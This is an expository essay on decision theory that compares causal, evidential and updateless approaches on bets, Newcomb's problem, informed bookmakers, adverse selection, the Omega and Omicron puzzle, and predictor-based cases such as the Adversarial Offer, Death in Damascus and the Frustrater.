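# When expected-value arguments for taking a bet fail against predictors and rivals who reward irrational betting

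## Bets, expected value and three ways to compute it

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcome. Its best-known rule is to maximise expected value: for each option, multiply every possible payoff by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the largest sum. The probabilities are the chooser's credences, or degrees of belief from 0 to 1. The rule is hard to fault for most bets, but it is contested when the other party to the bet has predicted what the chooser will do, or when somebody pays people for being disposed to accept or refuse bets. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have built rival decision theories around such cases.

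### An ordinary bet

*Newcomb's problem*, a University of Notre Dame teaching handout, describes a bet on a fair coin in which you win $5 if it lands heads and lose $3 if it lands tails. The expected value of accepting is ½ × $5 + ½ × (−$3) = $1. Refusing is worth $0, so it seems you should accept. A person who takes this bet every day gains about $1 a day on average, and has no reason to refuse it on any single day. If the coin may be biased and your credence in heads is p, accepting is worth 8p − 3 dollars, which is positive whenever p is above 3/8.

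Money stands here for whatever the chooser values, which is a simplification. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the problem with this using a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the player receives £2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli's explanation was that an extra pound matters less to the rich than to the poor, and on his model someone with £1,000 should pay no more than £10.95. The difficulties that predictors create don't depend on this effect, so we can treat every dollar as equally valuable.

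Concluding that you should accept the bet because it is worth a dollar on average requires four assumptions, which are so natural in the coin case that hardly anyone would state them.

One assumption is that your choice has no bearing on the outcome: accepting the bet neither causes the coin to land a certain way nor indicates how it will land. Schwarz gives an example where accepting a bet does causally affect its outcome. You are nearly certain that you will buy no bets today, and someone offers you a bet that pays £1 if you buy no bets today. By your present credences the bet is worth almost £1, but buying it ensures that it pays nothing, so you would be foolish to pay even ten pence for it.

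You also assume that the offer carries no information about how the coin landed. If the person offering the bet has already peeked at the coin and wants to make money, the offer itself should lower your credence in heads. Once your credence drops below 3/8, the bet is bad, even though the coin and the stakes haven't changed.

The calculation also assumes that nobody pays you anything else for accepting or refusing. The Notre Dame handout covers this by stipulating that taking the bet has no other costs. If a bystander paid $2 to everyone who turned the bet down, refusing would be better by a dollar, though the original calculation would still be correct for the bet's own payoffs.

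Finally, you judge the bet on the information you have now. Suppose you have just watched the coin land tails and someone asks whether you want to be in on the bet. By your present credences it is worth −$3, although agreeing to it was worth $1 when judged ex ante, or from before the toss. Ordinary expected-value reasoning uses your present credences, and nobody would object to that in this example.

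### Credence as a betting price

The probabilities in these sums are the chooser's own credences, and the classical way to measure them is with a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If your credence in rain is x, the ticket's expected payoff is £x, so £x is the most you should pay for it. The highest price you would pay therefore reveals your credence. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and treated the credence and the price as the same thing.

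This link between belief and price supports a well-known argument that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. In Schwarz's version, A and B cannot both be true, and someone has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where probability theory requires 0.6. She will pay £0.40 for a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, and £0.20 for a similar ticket on B. She will also sell, for £0.50, a ticket that pays £1 if either is true. After these trades, she has spent £0.60 and received £0.50. If A or B turns out to be true, she collects £1 on one ticket and pays out £1 on the ticket she sold. If neither is true, no more money changes hands. Either way, she loses £0.10. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee her a loss.

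Anyone whose prices break the laws of probability is open to some Dutch book. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that prices obeying those laws are not open to one, given certain limits on the bets allowed. The theorem's implications for rational belief are less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person with incoherent credences can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who took the other side of each ticket would give her a sure gain. Schwarz imagines a Frenchman who richly rewards people for beliefs that break the laws of probability, which would make those beliefs profitable but no more reasonable.

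So the Dutch book is poor evidence that incoherent people will go broke. It is better evidence that the credences themselves are faulty. The two tickets she bought are together equivalent to the one she sold, so she has priced the same thing at both £0.60 and £0.50. Ramsey, who first sketched the argument, and de Finetti both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency.

### Newcomb's problem

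In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised the now-standard example of a choice that indicates something it cannot cause, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, often called Omega by later writers, has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all this, and nobody can change the contents now.

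| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked readers to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, put a number on it, 90 per cent, which gives:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

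On these figures, the expected value of one-boxing is almost $800,000 higher, and it would still be higher with a much less accurate predictor. Gardner's 1974 *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers about the puzzle. Many of the readers had worked out that one-boxing has the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Eighty-nine would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or proposed to cheat.

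The calculation requires that the predictor expected 90 per cent of one-boxers to one-box, as the standard problem stipulates. Schmidtz and Wright, crediting Isaac Levi, note that it is not enough for 90 per cent of the forecasts to be correct. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 100 people and two-boxing for 900, and is right about 90 per cent of each group. Then 180 people one-box, 90 as predicted and 90 contrary to the prediction, and only half of them find the million.

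The argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on the predictor's record. The million is either in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it isn't, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it pays more in every state of the world. Nozick pointed out that people who reason this way fully expect to leave with $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. They attribute one-boxers' larger winnings to [a set-up that rewards irrationality], but whether this is a good reply is disputed.

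Schwarz makes the point clearer by imagining a friend who helped fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which option would be better for you. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. You know this advice before you receive it, so it is hard to see why you should need the friend in order to follow it.

However, dominance arguments can go wrong. A student reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she goes out. Her mistake is to treat passing as settled when it depends on her choice. In Schwarz's version, her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, and the four outcomes are worth 1 (study and pass), −8 (study and fail), 5 (pass without studying) and −2 (fail without studying). Studying then has an expected value of 0.1, compared with −0.6 for going out.

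The meaning of "depended" determines whether two-boxers make the same mistake. In Nozick's test case, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a taste for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since no choice of career can change who the man's father is. If that is right, an act can be evidence about a state without giving anyone a reason to set dominance aside. Nozick also cautioned that an easy case does not settle a similar hard one until somebody explains why the hard one is harder.

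### Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) each build one reading of "depended" into the arithmetic. Write a for an act, k for a state of the world that the act cannot influence, and V(a and k) for the payoff of doing a when k holds. P is your present credence. Then:

CDT: value of a = the sum, over all states k, of P(k) × V(a and k)

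EDT: value of a = the sum, over all states k, of P(k given a) × V(a and k)

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, set the two out in nearly this form. The two differ only in the weight they give each state. An evidential decision theorist weights state k by its probability given that you do a, while a causal decision theorist uses k's unconditional probability, because doing a will not change whether k holds.

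Newcomb's problem needs only two states, one where the million is in the box and one where it isn't. Let p be your credence that it is. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is, in agreement with dominance. Under EDT, the probability that the million is in the box is 0.9 if you one-box and 0.1 if you two-box, which gives the $900,000 and $101,000 computed above.

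EDT is older than CDT and goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which treats preference between acts as a comparison of conditional expectations. Jeffrey later described Newcomb's problem, in *Decision*, as one where acts look like "mere symptoms of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could". CDT began as a repair to EDT, which Paul Weirich traces, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability that the state would obtain if you performed the act. Lewis published the formula with fixed weights P(k) in 1981, taking each k to be a full account of how the things you care about depend on what you do. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Stalnaker's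 and Lewis's versions give the same values as long as there is always a fact about what each act would lead to. There is no such reconciliation between CDT and EDT, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus on which is right.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) changes what the chooser evaluates. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, as a way for a decision algorithm to choose its outputs. The object of choice is a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each situation you might find yourself in, and the credences are those you had before observing anything:

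UDT: value of a policy = the sum, over all possible courses of events h, of P(h if you follow the policy) × V(h)

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure in two steps. The agent first finds the policy with the highest value, without using any observations. When an observation arrives, the agent looks up what the policy prescribes for it and does that.

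A policy can still depend on what you see. Suppose you can watch the coin land before deciding whether to take the $5 and $3 bet. Of the four possible policies, always accepting is worth $1, always refusing is worth $0, accepting only on heads is worth ½ × $5 = $2.50, and accepting only on tails is worth −$1.50. Accepting only on heads is best, as common sense suggests, and someone who saw tails and then applied CDT or EDT would also refuse.

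A difference appears only when what you would do in one situation affects your payoff in another, as can happen with a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that choosing policies is never worse, because an agent who chooses policies can always imitate one who updates, but the reverse is not always possible. This is true ex ante, but it leaves open why someone who already knows how the coin fell should care about the ex ante expected value. Choosing a policy instead of an act is also not enough. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes clear that the agent must also stop conditioning on the observation, because otherwise the situations that the observation rules out carry no weight.

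In Newcomb's problem you observe nothing that bears on the forecast, so there are two policies to compare. Whichever you follow, the predictor has a 90 per cent chance of forecasting it correctly, so one-boxing is again worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

| | Ordinary coin bet | Newcomb's problem, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | accept $1, refuse $0 | both boxes better by $1,000 |
| EDT | accept $1, refuse $0 | one box $900,000, both $101,000 |
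| UDT | accept $1, refuse $0 | one box $900,000, both $101,000 |

The values in the middle column agree for three reasons. Accepting the coin bet is not evidence of heads, so P(heads given that you accept) equals P(heads), and the CDT and EDT sums are the same. You have learned nothing about the coin, from the offer or otherwise, so your present credence equals your prior, and UDT uses the same probability. Finally, nobody pays you for anything but the toss, so the only payoffs are $5, −$3 and $0.

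Each kind of problem case violates one of these assumptions. If an opponent knows more than you do and picks which bets to offer, the offer itself gives you information. If a seller predicts whether you will buy, or if you are betting on the past causes of your own choice, your choice is evidence about what you will win. The bets that lose money for evidential decision theorists exploit the same link, by charging them for acts that are evidence of a good outcome but do nothing to cause it. Someone who judges each offer in a series only on the information they have at the time can end up worse off, and a request to pay after you have lost a coin toss raises the question of whether current information is the right standard. Nomega, a rival of Omega, rewards people who are predicted to refuse Omega's request, which violates the assumption that nobody rewards you separately for how you are disposed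 to choose.

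## When the offer of a bet is itself evidence

The price a person would give for a ticket that pays £1 if she wins is supposed to reveal her credence. But someone has to offer her the ticket to find out that price, and the offer may change her credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, call this the interference problem. Whether she would bet depends on her credence after the offer, which may differ from her credence now. It also depends on how betting would affect the outcome she is betting on.

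### How bets interfere with credences

Frank Ramsey noticed this problem in 1926, in the essay where he sketched the Dutch book. He thought that offering bets was a basically sound way to measure belief, but an inexact one, partly because "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter [one's] state of opinion". He compared it to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which rearranges the other charges and so changes the field you are measuring.

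Sometimes taking a bet causally affects whether you win it. You may be fairly confident that you will fall asleep tonight, but if you bet on it, you might lie awake trying to win. Someone who bets that she will be happy next week may spend the week worrying about the bet. Schwarz gives the extreme case, a bet that you will buy no bets today, which you lose by buying it.

In other cases the bet has no effect on the outcome but is evidence about it. A person who offers you a bet may know more than you do, and so may a person who eagerly accepts yours. Your own choice to bet can also be evidence. If you are confident that you are not a gambler and someone offers you a bet on that, accepting would be some evidence that you are one.

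CDT and EDT disagree about the gambler. Both theories take account of the offer, which has already happened by the time you choose. But a single bet does not turn anyone into a gambler, so CDT ignores what your acceptance would reveal. Rabinowicz and Eriksson's rule for a causal decision theorist is, roughly, that a bet on A is acceptable if

price ÷ prize ≤ P(A would be true if you made the bet, given that you have the chance to make it)

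An evidential decision theorist would replace the right-hand side with the probability of A given that you are offered the bet and take it. Either way, the right-hand side equals your plain credence in A only when the offer and the bet make no relevant difference.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson object to waiting until the offer has changed your mind and then reading your new credence off the price, because the bet was meant to measure the credence you had before the offer. They also describe a case where your willingness to bet doesn't reveal even the later credence. A bookie offers to trade a ticket with you, but will only tell you whether you are buying or selling after you have agreed. Suppose the ticket pays £1 if it wins, the price is £0.50 and your credence that it will win is ½. The offer gives you no reason to change your credence, because you don't know which side the bookie wants. But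 if he knows whether the ticket will win, he will choose the side that costs you £0.50. If the chance that he knows is s, the deal is worth −£0.50 × s to you, so you should refuse it even though the price matches your credence.

This could look like a problem for the Dutch book argument, which needs people to have settled prices at which they would either buy or sell. If an offer to sell you a ticket lowers your credence and an offer to buy one raises it, there may be no such price. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, avoids the problem by stipulating that the cunning bettor knows the agent's odds but otherwise knows nothing about the world that the agent doesn't. This is artificial but seems harmless if the point is only to expose inconsistent prices. However, it means the argument is no guide to dealing with real bookmakers.

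Brian Hedden has a separate objection to reading prices off credences, which Pettigrew (2018) discusses in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. Hedden holds that expected utility fixes the right price, which can differ from the price suggested by your credence in the proposition alone. Suppose a man is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 20 per cent confident that it won't. Going by his credence in rain, a ticket that pays £100 if it rains is worth £60, so he should be glad to sell one for £65. But his expected value for selling is 0.6 × (−£35) + 0.2 × £65 = −£8.

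One of Pettigrew's replies is that such a person may follow either rule. He adds that the two rules agree whenever someone's credences obey the laws of probability, so Hedden's objection only concerns people with incoherent credences, whereas anyone can meet a well-informed bookie. But Hedden's formula weights each outcome by its probability given the act, so if buying a ticket were evidence about rain, the two rules could disagree for coherent people too.

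### Strangers who may know the result

Suppose there is a presidential election tomorrow and you give each of the two candidates a 50 per cent chance. A stranger offers you a bet in which he pays you $20 if the first candidate wins and you pay him $10 if she loses. Rischel (2019) asks in *Bets and updating* whether you should accept. The bet appears to be worth ½ × $20 − ½ × $10 = $5.

Now suppose that a share s of the strangers who might approach you know who will win, and offer the bet only when you are going to lose it. The rest know nothing and offer it regardless. Then:

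P(offer, and you would win) = ½ × (1 − s)

P(offer, and you would lose) = ½ × (1 − s) + ½ × s = ½

P(you would win, given an offer) = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

At these stakes you need a one-in-three chance of winning to break even, and that is your chance when s = ½.

| Share of strangers who know (s) | Chance of winning, given an offer | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $5.00 |
| ¼ | 0.43 | $2.86 |
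| ½ | 0.33 | $0 |
| ¾ | 0.20 | −$4.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −$10.00 |

The informed strangers stay silent half the time, so at s = ½ they make only a third of the offers you receive, but those offers are enough to cancel your gains from everybody else.

How large s is depends on things the story leaves out, including the size of the bet. Rischel asks whether you would accept the same odds with $10,000 at stake instead of $10. A person who is prepared to lose $20,000 has probably looked into the election carefully, so it can be sensible to take the small bet and refuse the large one, even if every dollar is equally valuable to you. The amount of evidence behind your own estimate also matters. Someone who has studied the polls for months should give less weight to a stranger's offer than someone who guessed.

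CDT, EDT and UDT all give the same advice. The stranger makes his offer before you choose and doesn't try to predict your choice, so CDT and EDT both use the figures in the table. UDT values the policy of accepting at 5 − 10s dollars ex ante, which is also positive when s is below ½. Informed opponents therefore pose no deep problem for expected-value reasoning. The $5 estimate was wrong only because it used a credence from before the offer.

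The agreement is less secure if the other party tells you the outcome. In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, a 2008 blog post, a time traveller invites you to toss a fair coin, which wins you $2 on heads and loses you $1 on tails. He adds, truthfully, that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. EDT and UDT decline, since anyone who tosses after hearing this loses $1. According to the post, Lewis's version of CDT also declines. But other versions, such as Gibbard and Harper's, depend on what would happen if you tossed, and they oddly favour the opposite of whatever you expect to do. If you are sure that you won't toss, the time traveller's report covers only coins that people do toss, so yours would have been as likely to land heads as tails, and tossing would have been worth $0.50. If you are sure that you will toss, tossing is worth −$1.

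This is the exception Gallow's result allows, since there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. A commenter on the post doubts that the time traveller could describe the actual future without telling you something about the merely possible one. If declining is still the obvious answer, as it seems to be, the case favours Lewis's version.

Knowing more about the outcome doesn't always protect a bettor against informed opponents. Pruss (2019), in *When being right doesn't pay*, imagines bets on two fair coins. Bob has peeked at the first and seen heads, while Alice has seen neither. The house offers to pay $10 if the first coin is heads, in return for $16 if the second is heads. Alice values this bet at ½ × $10 − ½ × $16 = −$3 and declines. Bob values it at $10 − ½ × $16 = $2 and accepts. If the house offered the same bet every time, Bob's peeking would make him money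 in the long run. But if the house also peeks, and offers this bet only when both coins are heads, Bob loses $6 whenever he accepts. A commenter points out that Bob goes wrong because he doesn't know the house's rule for making offers. If he knew it, he would refuse this one, and his peeking would help him again. That diagnosis seems correct, though as the commenter also says, people outside casinos and textbooks rarely know the rule.

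The general phenomenon is called adverse selection. Siegelman (2004) explains in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* that insurers coined the phrase for customers who use private knowledge of their own risks when deciding whether to buy. For example, life insurance at the average price is a bargain for a man who knows he will die tomorrow. In work that began with a 1970 paper, George Akerlof showed that private information can shut down markets that would otherwise work well, according to Autor (2016) in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*. Similarly, once s exceeds ½ in the election example, you should refuse everybody, including the ignorant strangers whose offers are worth $5 to you.

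Bookmakers have the same worry about their customers. In a comment on Rischel's post, Gwern writes that they limit well-informed bettors to small bets, then adjust their odds based on what those bettors were willing to bet on. They accept some losing bets because the bets are informative.

A bet can be bad even when the offer makes the proposition more likely. Suppose there is gold behind one of a million doors. The host takes the door with the gold and two others chosen at random, picks one of the three at random, and offers you an even-money bet of a dollar that the gold is behind it. The offer should raise your credence in that door from one in a million to one in three, but you should still refuse, because you would lose about 33 cents on average. The evidence an offer gives you depends on how the person making it chose it.

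### Omega and Omicron

Rischel points out that if you lower your credence to match the other side's odds and refuse the bet every time somebody offers you a five-cent bet, you will be hard to exploit by betting but very easy to fool. Anyone could change your opinion of the election by offering you a bet that you are sure to decline.

Rischel turns this into a puzzle about two superintelligences, Omega and Omicron, both excellent at predicting the election and you. Omega mainly wants money, so it offers you the most profitable bet that you would accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants you to have false beliefs about the election, so it looks for bets that you would refuse and whose offer would push your credence in the wrong direction. Rischel asks what your policy should be when one of them offers you a bet and you can't tell which.

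If you are the sort of person who accepts the $20 and $10 bet on the first candidate, Omicron has no reason to offer it to you. The offer must therefore have come from Omega, which means the candidate will lose and you will pay $10.

If you refuse the bet and update, you treat the offer as a sign that the candidate will lose. Omega can't make money from you, so it doesn't offer you the bet. Omicron offers it when the candidate will win, and you end up with your $10 and a false belief.

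The remaining policy is to refuse without updating, which neither of them can exploit. But your credence that the candidate will win is then still ½, so you still calculate that the bet is worth $5. Rischel finds it perplexing that you think the bet is very good and yet don't want it.

XelaP, commenting on the post, replies that this would never happen if the predictors were good enough, because they would foresee that you would neither take the bet nor change your mind, and so wouldn't approach you. Another commenter, Jiro, doubts that such predictors are possible. If you try to simulate Omega while Omega simulates you, Omega would seem to need to solve the halting problem, which means determining for any program whether it ever stops. No algorithm can do this for every program. XelaP answers that Omega doesn't need a general solution and only has to predict you with high probability.

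XelaP is right that perfect predictors would leave you alone, but this doesn't settle whether your policy is rational. They leave you alone because you would refuse a bet you considered good, and the question was whether refusing makes sense. Other people also offer bets. A third commenter, Dagon, asks how likely you thought it was, before any offer, that one would come from Omega or from Omicron. We can work out an answer if we add an ordinary stranger to the story.

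Suppose one potential bettor is considering you today. There is a 40 per cent chance it is Omega, a 40 per cent chance it is Omicron, and a 20 per cent chance it is a stranger who knows nothing and makes the offer regardless. Omega and Omicron predict perfectly, and this is the only bet available.

| Your policy | Who would offer you the bet | Chance of winning, given an offer | Value of the policy, ex ante |
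|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The stranger, or Omega if the candidate will lose | 0.25 | −$1 |
| Refuse and update | The stranger, or Omicron if the candidate will win | 0.75 | $0 |
| Refuse without updating | The stranger | 0.50 | $0 |

The −$1 is the average gain from the stranger, 0.2 × $5 = $1, minus the average loss to Omega, 0.4 × ½ × $10 = $2.

In the bottom row, your credence of ½ is right. Only strangers make offers to people who refuse without updating, so the bets you turn down are worth $5. But they are worth that much only because you refuse, since half of your offers would come from Omega if you were disposed to accept.

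It wouldn't help to update in the opposite direction and become *more* confident in the candidate when you're offered the bet, because Omicron would then make the offer when she was going to lose. Omicron can exploit any shift in your credence that it can predict.

The decision theories disagree about this version of the puzzle. Under EDT, you should refuse, because your chance of winning given that you accept is 0.25, which makes accepting worth 0.25 × $20 − 0.75 × $10 = −$2.50. You can coherently think a bet is good while expecting to lose it if you accept. Under UDT, you should also refuse, because the policy of accepting is worth −$1 ex ante.

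CDT has no stable answer. If you are sure you will refuse, you can infer that the offer came from a stranger, so accepting looks $5 better than refusing. If you are sure you will accept, accepting is worth −$2.50, so refusing looks better. An act is ratifiable if CDT still recommends it once you are sure you will perform it, so neither act is ratifiable here. If your credence that you will accept is a, CDT values accepting at 5 − 7.5a dollars, so it recommends accepting when a is below 2/3.

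Much of this depends on numbers that Rischel's story doesn't supply. The ex ante value of accepting is $5 times the difference between the stranger's probability and Omega's, so if the stranger is more probable, you should accept under all three theories. Omicron's probability doesn't affect your winnings and matters only if false beliefs about the election harm you. If they don't, UDT ranks the two ways of refusing equally. If Omega sometimes mistakes refusers for accepters, some of the offers that reach a refuser will be Omega's, and her credence should fall below ½ after all.

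### A dollar for people who won't take it

In a simpler case without a bet, Omega offers you $1 and explains that it makes this offer if and only if it predicts that you won't take the money. Should you take the dollar?

Since you can simply take the dollar, the offer is evidence only about you. If Omega is never wrong, it makes the offer only to people who won't take the dollar. Before any offer is made, a policy of taking the dollar and a policy of refusing it are therefore both worth nothing, so UDT is indifferent between them. Under CDT, you should take the dollar, because a dollar is better than nothing. EDT gives no answer, because it requires the expected payoff given that you take the dollar, which is undefined when you are certain that you won't.

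Some people draw a stranger conclusion: if you take the dollar, you don't exist. Omega makes the offer only to people who will refuse it, so anyone who takes it can't be real. She might be a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. But Omega could predict her choice without simulating her, just as you can predict that water will boil without tracking its molecules. It is more natural to say that if you take the dollar, Omega has made a mistake. Strictly speaking, it can't all be true that Omega is infallible, that the offer is genuine and that the person takes the money, and the story doesn't determine which of these to give up.

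The puzzle disappears if Omega is even slightly unreliable. Suppose it mistakes one taker in a billion for a refuser. The policy of taking the dollar is then worth a billionth of a dollar, which is more than nothing, so UDT takes it. EDT also takes it, because it can now assign a value of $1 to taking the offered dollar. CDT takes the dollar even if Omega is perfectly reliable.

The theories disagree again when a larger prize is involved. In *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, you have an envelope in which someone called Alpha may have put £1 million. Omega, who is always right, offers you £10 and tells you that it predicted you would refuse if and only if the million is in the envelope. One participant in the discussion wants to refuse because people who refuse find the million. Another replies that your choice doesn't affect what is in the envelope, only whether Omega turns up with £10.

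EDT recommends refusing the £10, as the first participant does, because refusing is correlated with getting £1 million and taking the money with getting £10. CDT recommends taking the £10, which is a gain whatever the envelope contains. To find out what UDT recommends, suppose that Alpha fills the envelope with probability q, regardless of what you would do, and that Omega visits exactly when its announcement would be true. Omega then visits takers when the envelope is empty and refusers when it is full. Both groups have the same chance q of getting the million, but takers also collect £10 whenever the envelope is empty, so their policy is worth (1 − q) × £10 more. UDT therefore recommends taking the £10, as CDT does. If Alpha had instead filled the envelope only for people it expected to refuse, refusers would get the million, and UDT would recommend refusing the £10.

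## Bets against a seller who predicts the buyer

Causal decision theorists had no stable advice to follow in the puzzle about Omega and Omicron. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which the same instability costs them money on average, even though they could keep it by not buying.

### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and you may buy at most one. Yesterday she predicted what you would do, and she put $3 in each box she thought you wouldn't buy. If she predicted that you would buy box 1, only box 2 contains money. If she predicted that you would buy neither, both boxes do. You and the seller agree that her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right. You know all the rules, and you have no coin or other randomising device to make your choice harder to predict.

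Your gain or loss, after paying for the box, is then:

| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| You buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| You buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| You buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you buy box 1, it contains money only if the seller's prediction was wrong, so your expected payoff is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. The expected payoff is the same for box 2 and $0 for buying neither, so you should refuse under EDT. You should also refuse under UDT, because a policy of buying either box is worth −$0.25 ex ante.

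CDT uses the credences you have before taking your own choice into account. Let p1, p2 and p0 be your credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. They add up to 1, and:

P(money in box 1) = p0 + p2

P(money in box 2) = p0 + p1

The sum of these is 2p0 + p1 + p2 = 1 + p0

The probabilities that each box contains money add up to 1 or more, so at least one of them must be ½ or more. Buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, while refusing has an expected value of $0, so under CDT you should buy.

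This works whatever you think the seller predicted. If you are 70 per cent confident that she predicted box 1 and 30 per cent confident that she predicted box 2, you expect to lose $0.10 by buying box 1 and gain $1.10 by buying box 2, so you buy box 2. Once you have paid, you can take your own choice into account as anybody else would, and you conclude that box 2 is probably empty. You now value its contents at 75 cents and, oddly, you knew before paying that you would.

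The seller can profit even if she predicts only slightly better than chance. Suppose her accuracy is ½ + e and the prize is X dollars. A causal decision theorist is sure to buy if ½ × X is more than $1, so X must be above $2. The seller makes money on average if (½ − e) × X is less than $1, so X must be below 2/(1 − 2e) dollars. If e is above zero, some values of X always meet both conditions.

| Seller's accuracy | Prizes at which she profits from a causal decision theorist |
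|---|---|
| 51% | between $2 and $2.04 |
| 60% | between $2 and $2.50 |
| 75% | between $2 and $4 |
| 90% | between $2 and $10 |

The case resembles the election bet with an informed stranger, but here the seller doesn't need to know more than you. Your choice only has to be evidence about what the boxes contain. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed, so that the seller would know exactly as much about the contents as you do.

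The seller's offer is also harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers in that problem leave $1,000 richer and can say that one-boxers were simply given better boxes. But here the causal decision theorist loses money on average. Other people also have a reason to make her the offer, since they profit from it, whereas nobody profits from giving away Newcomb's million. In a longer version, she foresees the sale and pays a fee to avoid it.

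### Death, the Frustrater and other relatives

The structure goes back to Death in Damascus, a case Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you he has an appointment with you. He wrote down the place long ago, after predicting where you would be, and his predictions are very reliable. The place is either Damascus or Aleppo, and you will die if you are there tomorrow.

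Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should go to Aleppo if you are more than 50 per cent confident that Death will be in Damascus, and stay in Damascus if you are less than 50 per cent confident. But as you become more confident that you will go to Aleppo, you should also become more confident that Death will be there, which is a reason to stay. Leaning towards staying likewise gives you a reason to go, so neither act is ratifiable.

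Death in Damascus is only a weak objection to CDT, since every option looks terrible whichever theory you follow. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells added a decent alternative in a case where you may take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. A predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. If he predicted that you would take one of them, he put all the money in the other, and if he predicted that you would take the envelope, he put $50 in each. By your credences, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, so under CDT you should pass up the envelope, even though you fully expect whichever box you take to be empty.

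A causal decision theorist who meets the Frustrater misses out on the $40 in the envelope. In the Adversarial Offer, her own money takes the place of the envelope, so she ends up with less than she started with.

Several other people independently found similar cases. In Stuart Armstrong's game, you say "zero" or "one", or you leave. If a predictor foresaw your word, you lose 1 unit and play again; if not, you win 3 units and the game ends. Under CDT, whatever you believe about the predictor, at least one of the two words has at least an even chance of surprising him. Playing therefore always seems to be worth at least ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If the predictor is perfect, a causal decision theorist keeps playing and losing forever. Abram Demski used related ideas to construct a Dutch book against CDT, and Spencer and Arif Ahmed have made similar arguments.

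### Could anyone predict the buyer?

The best defence of CDT would be that nobody could run this sale. If the reason is that causal decision theorists are too hard to predict, they would have to be completely unpredictable, because any edge over guessing is enough for the seller.

People are not very good at being unpredictable, even when they try. In rock-paper-scissors, players know that their opponent will exploit any pattern in their moves. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online bot that predicts its opponents' moves from their past moves and other players' games. By October 2020, the bot had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost, so it won about 62 per cent of the rounds that weren't draws. If each box cost $1, a seller who predicted buyers' choices between two boxes equally well could offer a prize of up to $2.61 without losing money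 on average.

We can also turn the game into a bet. Suppose the bot's owner pays you $6 if you win a round, and you pay $5 if you lose. Each move the bot could make loses to one of your moves, beats another and draws with the third. The causal values of your three moves therefore add up to $6 − $5 = $1 whatever you think the bot will do, so at least one move is worth 33 cents or more. But if you do as well as the bot's past opponents, you will lose about 79 cents per round, leaving out draws. The comparison is imperfect because the bot has many rounds to study you and the seller may have only one. Still, the bet is hard to dismiss because someone could offer it today.

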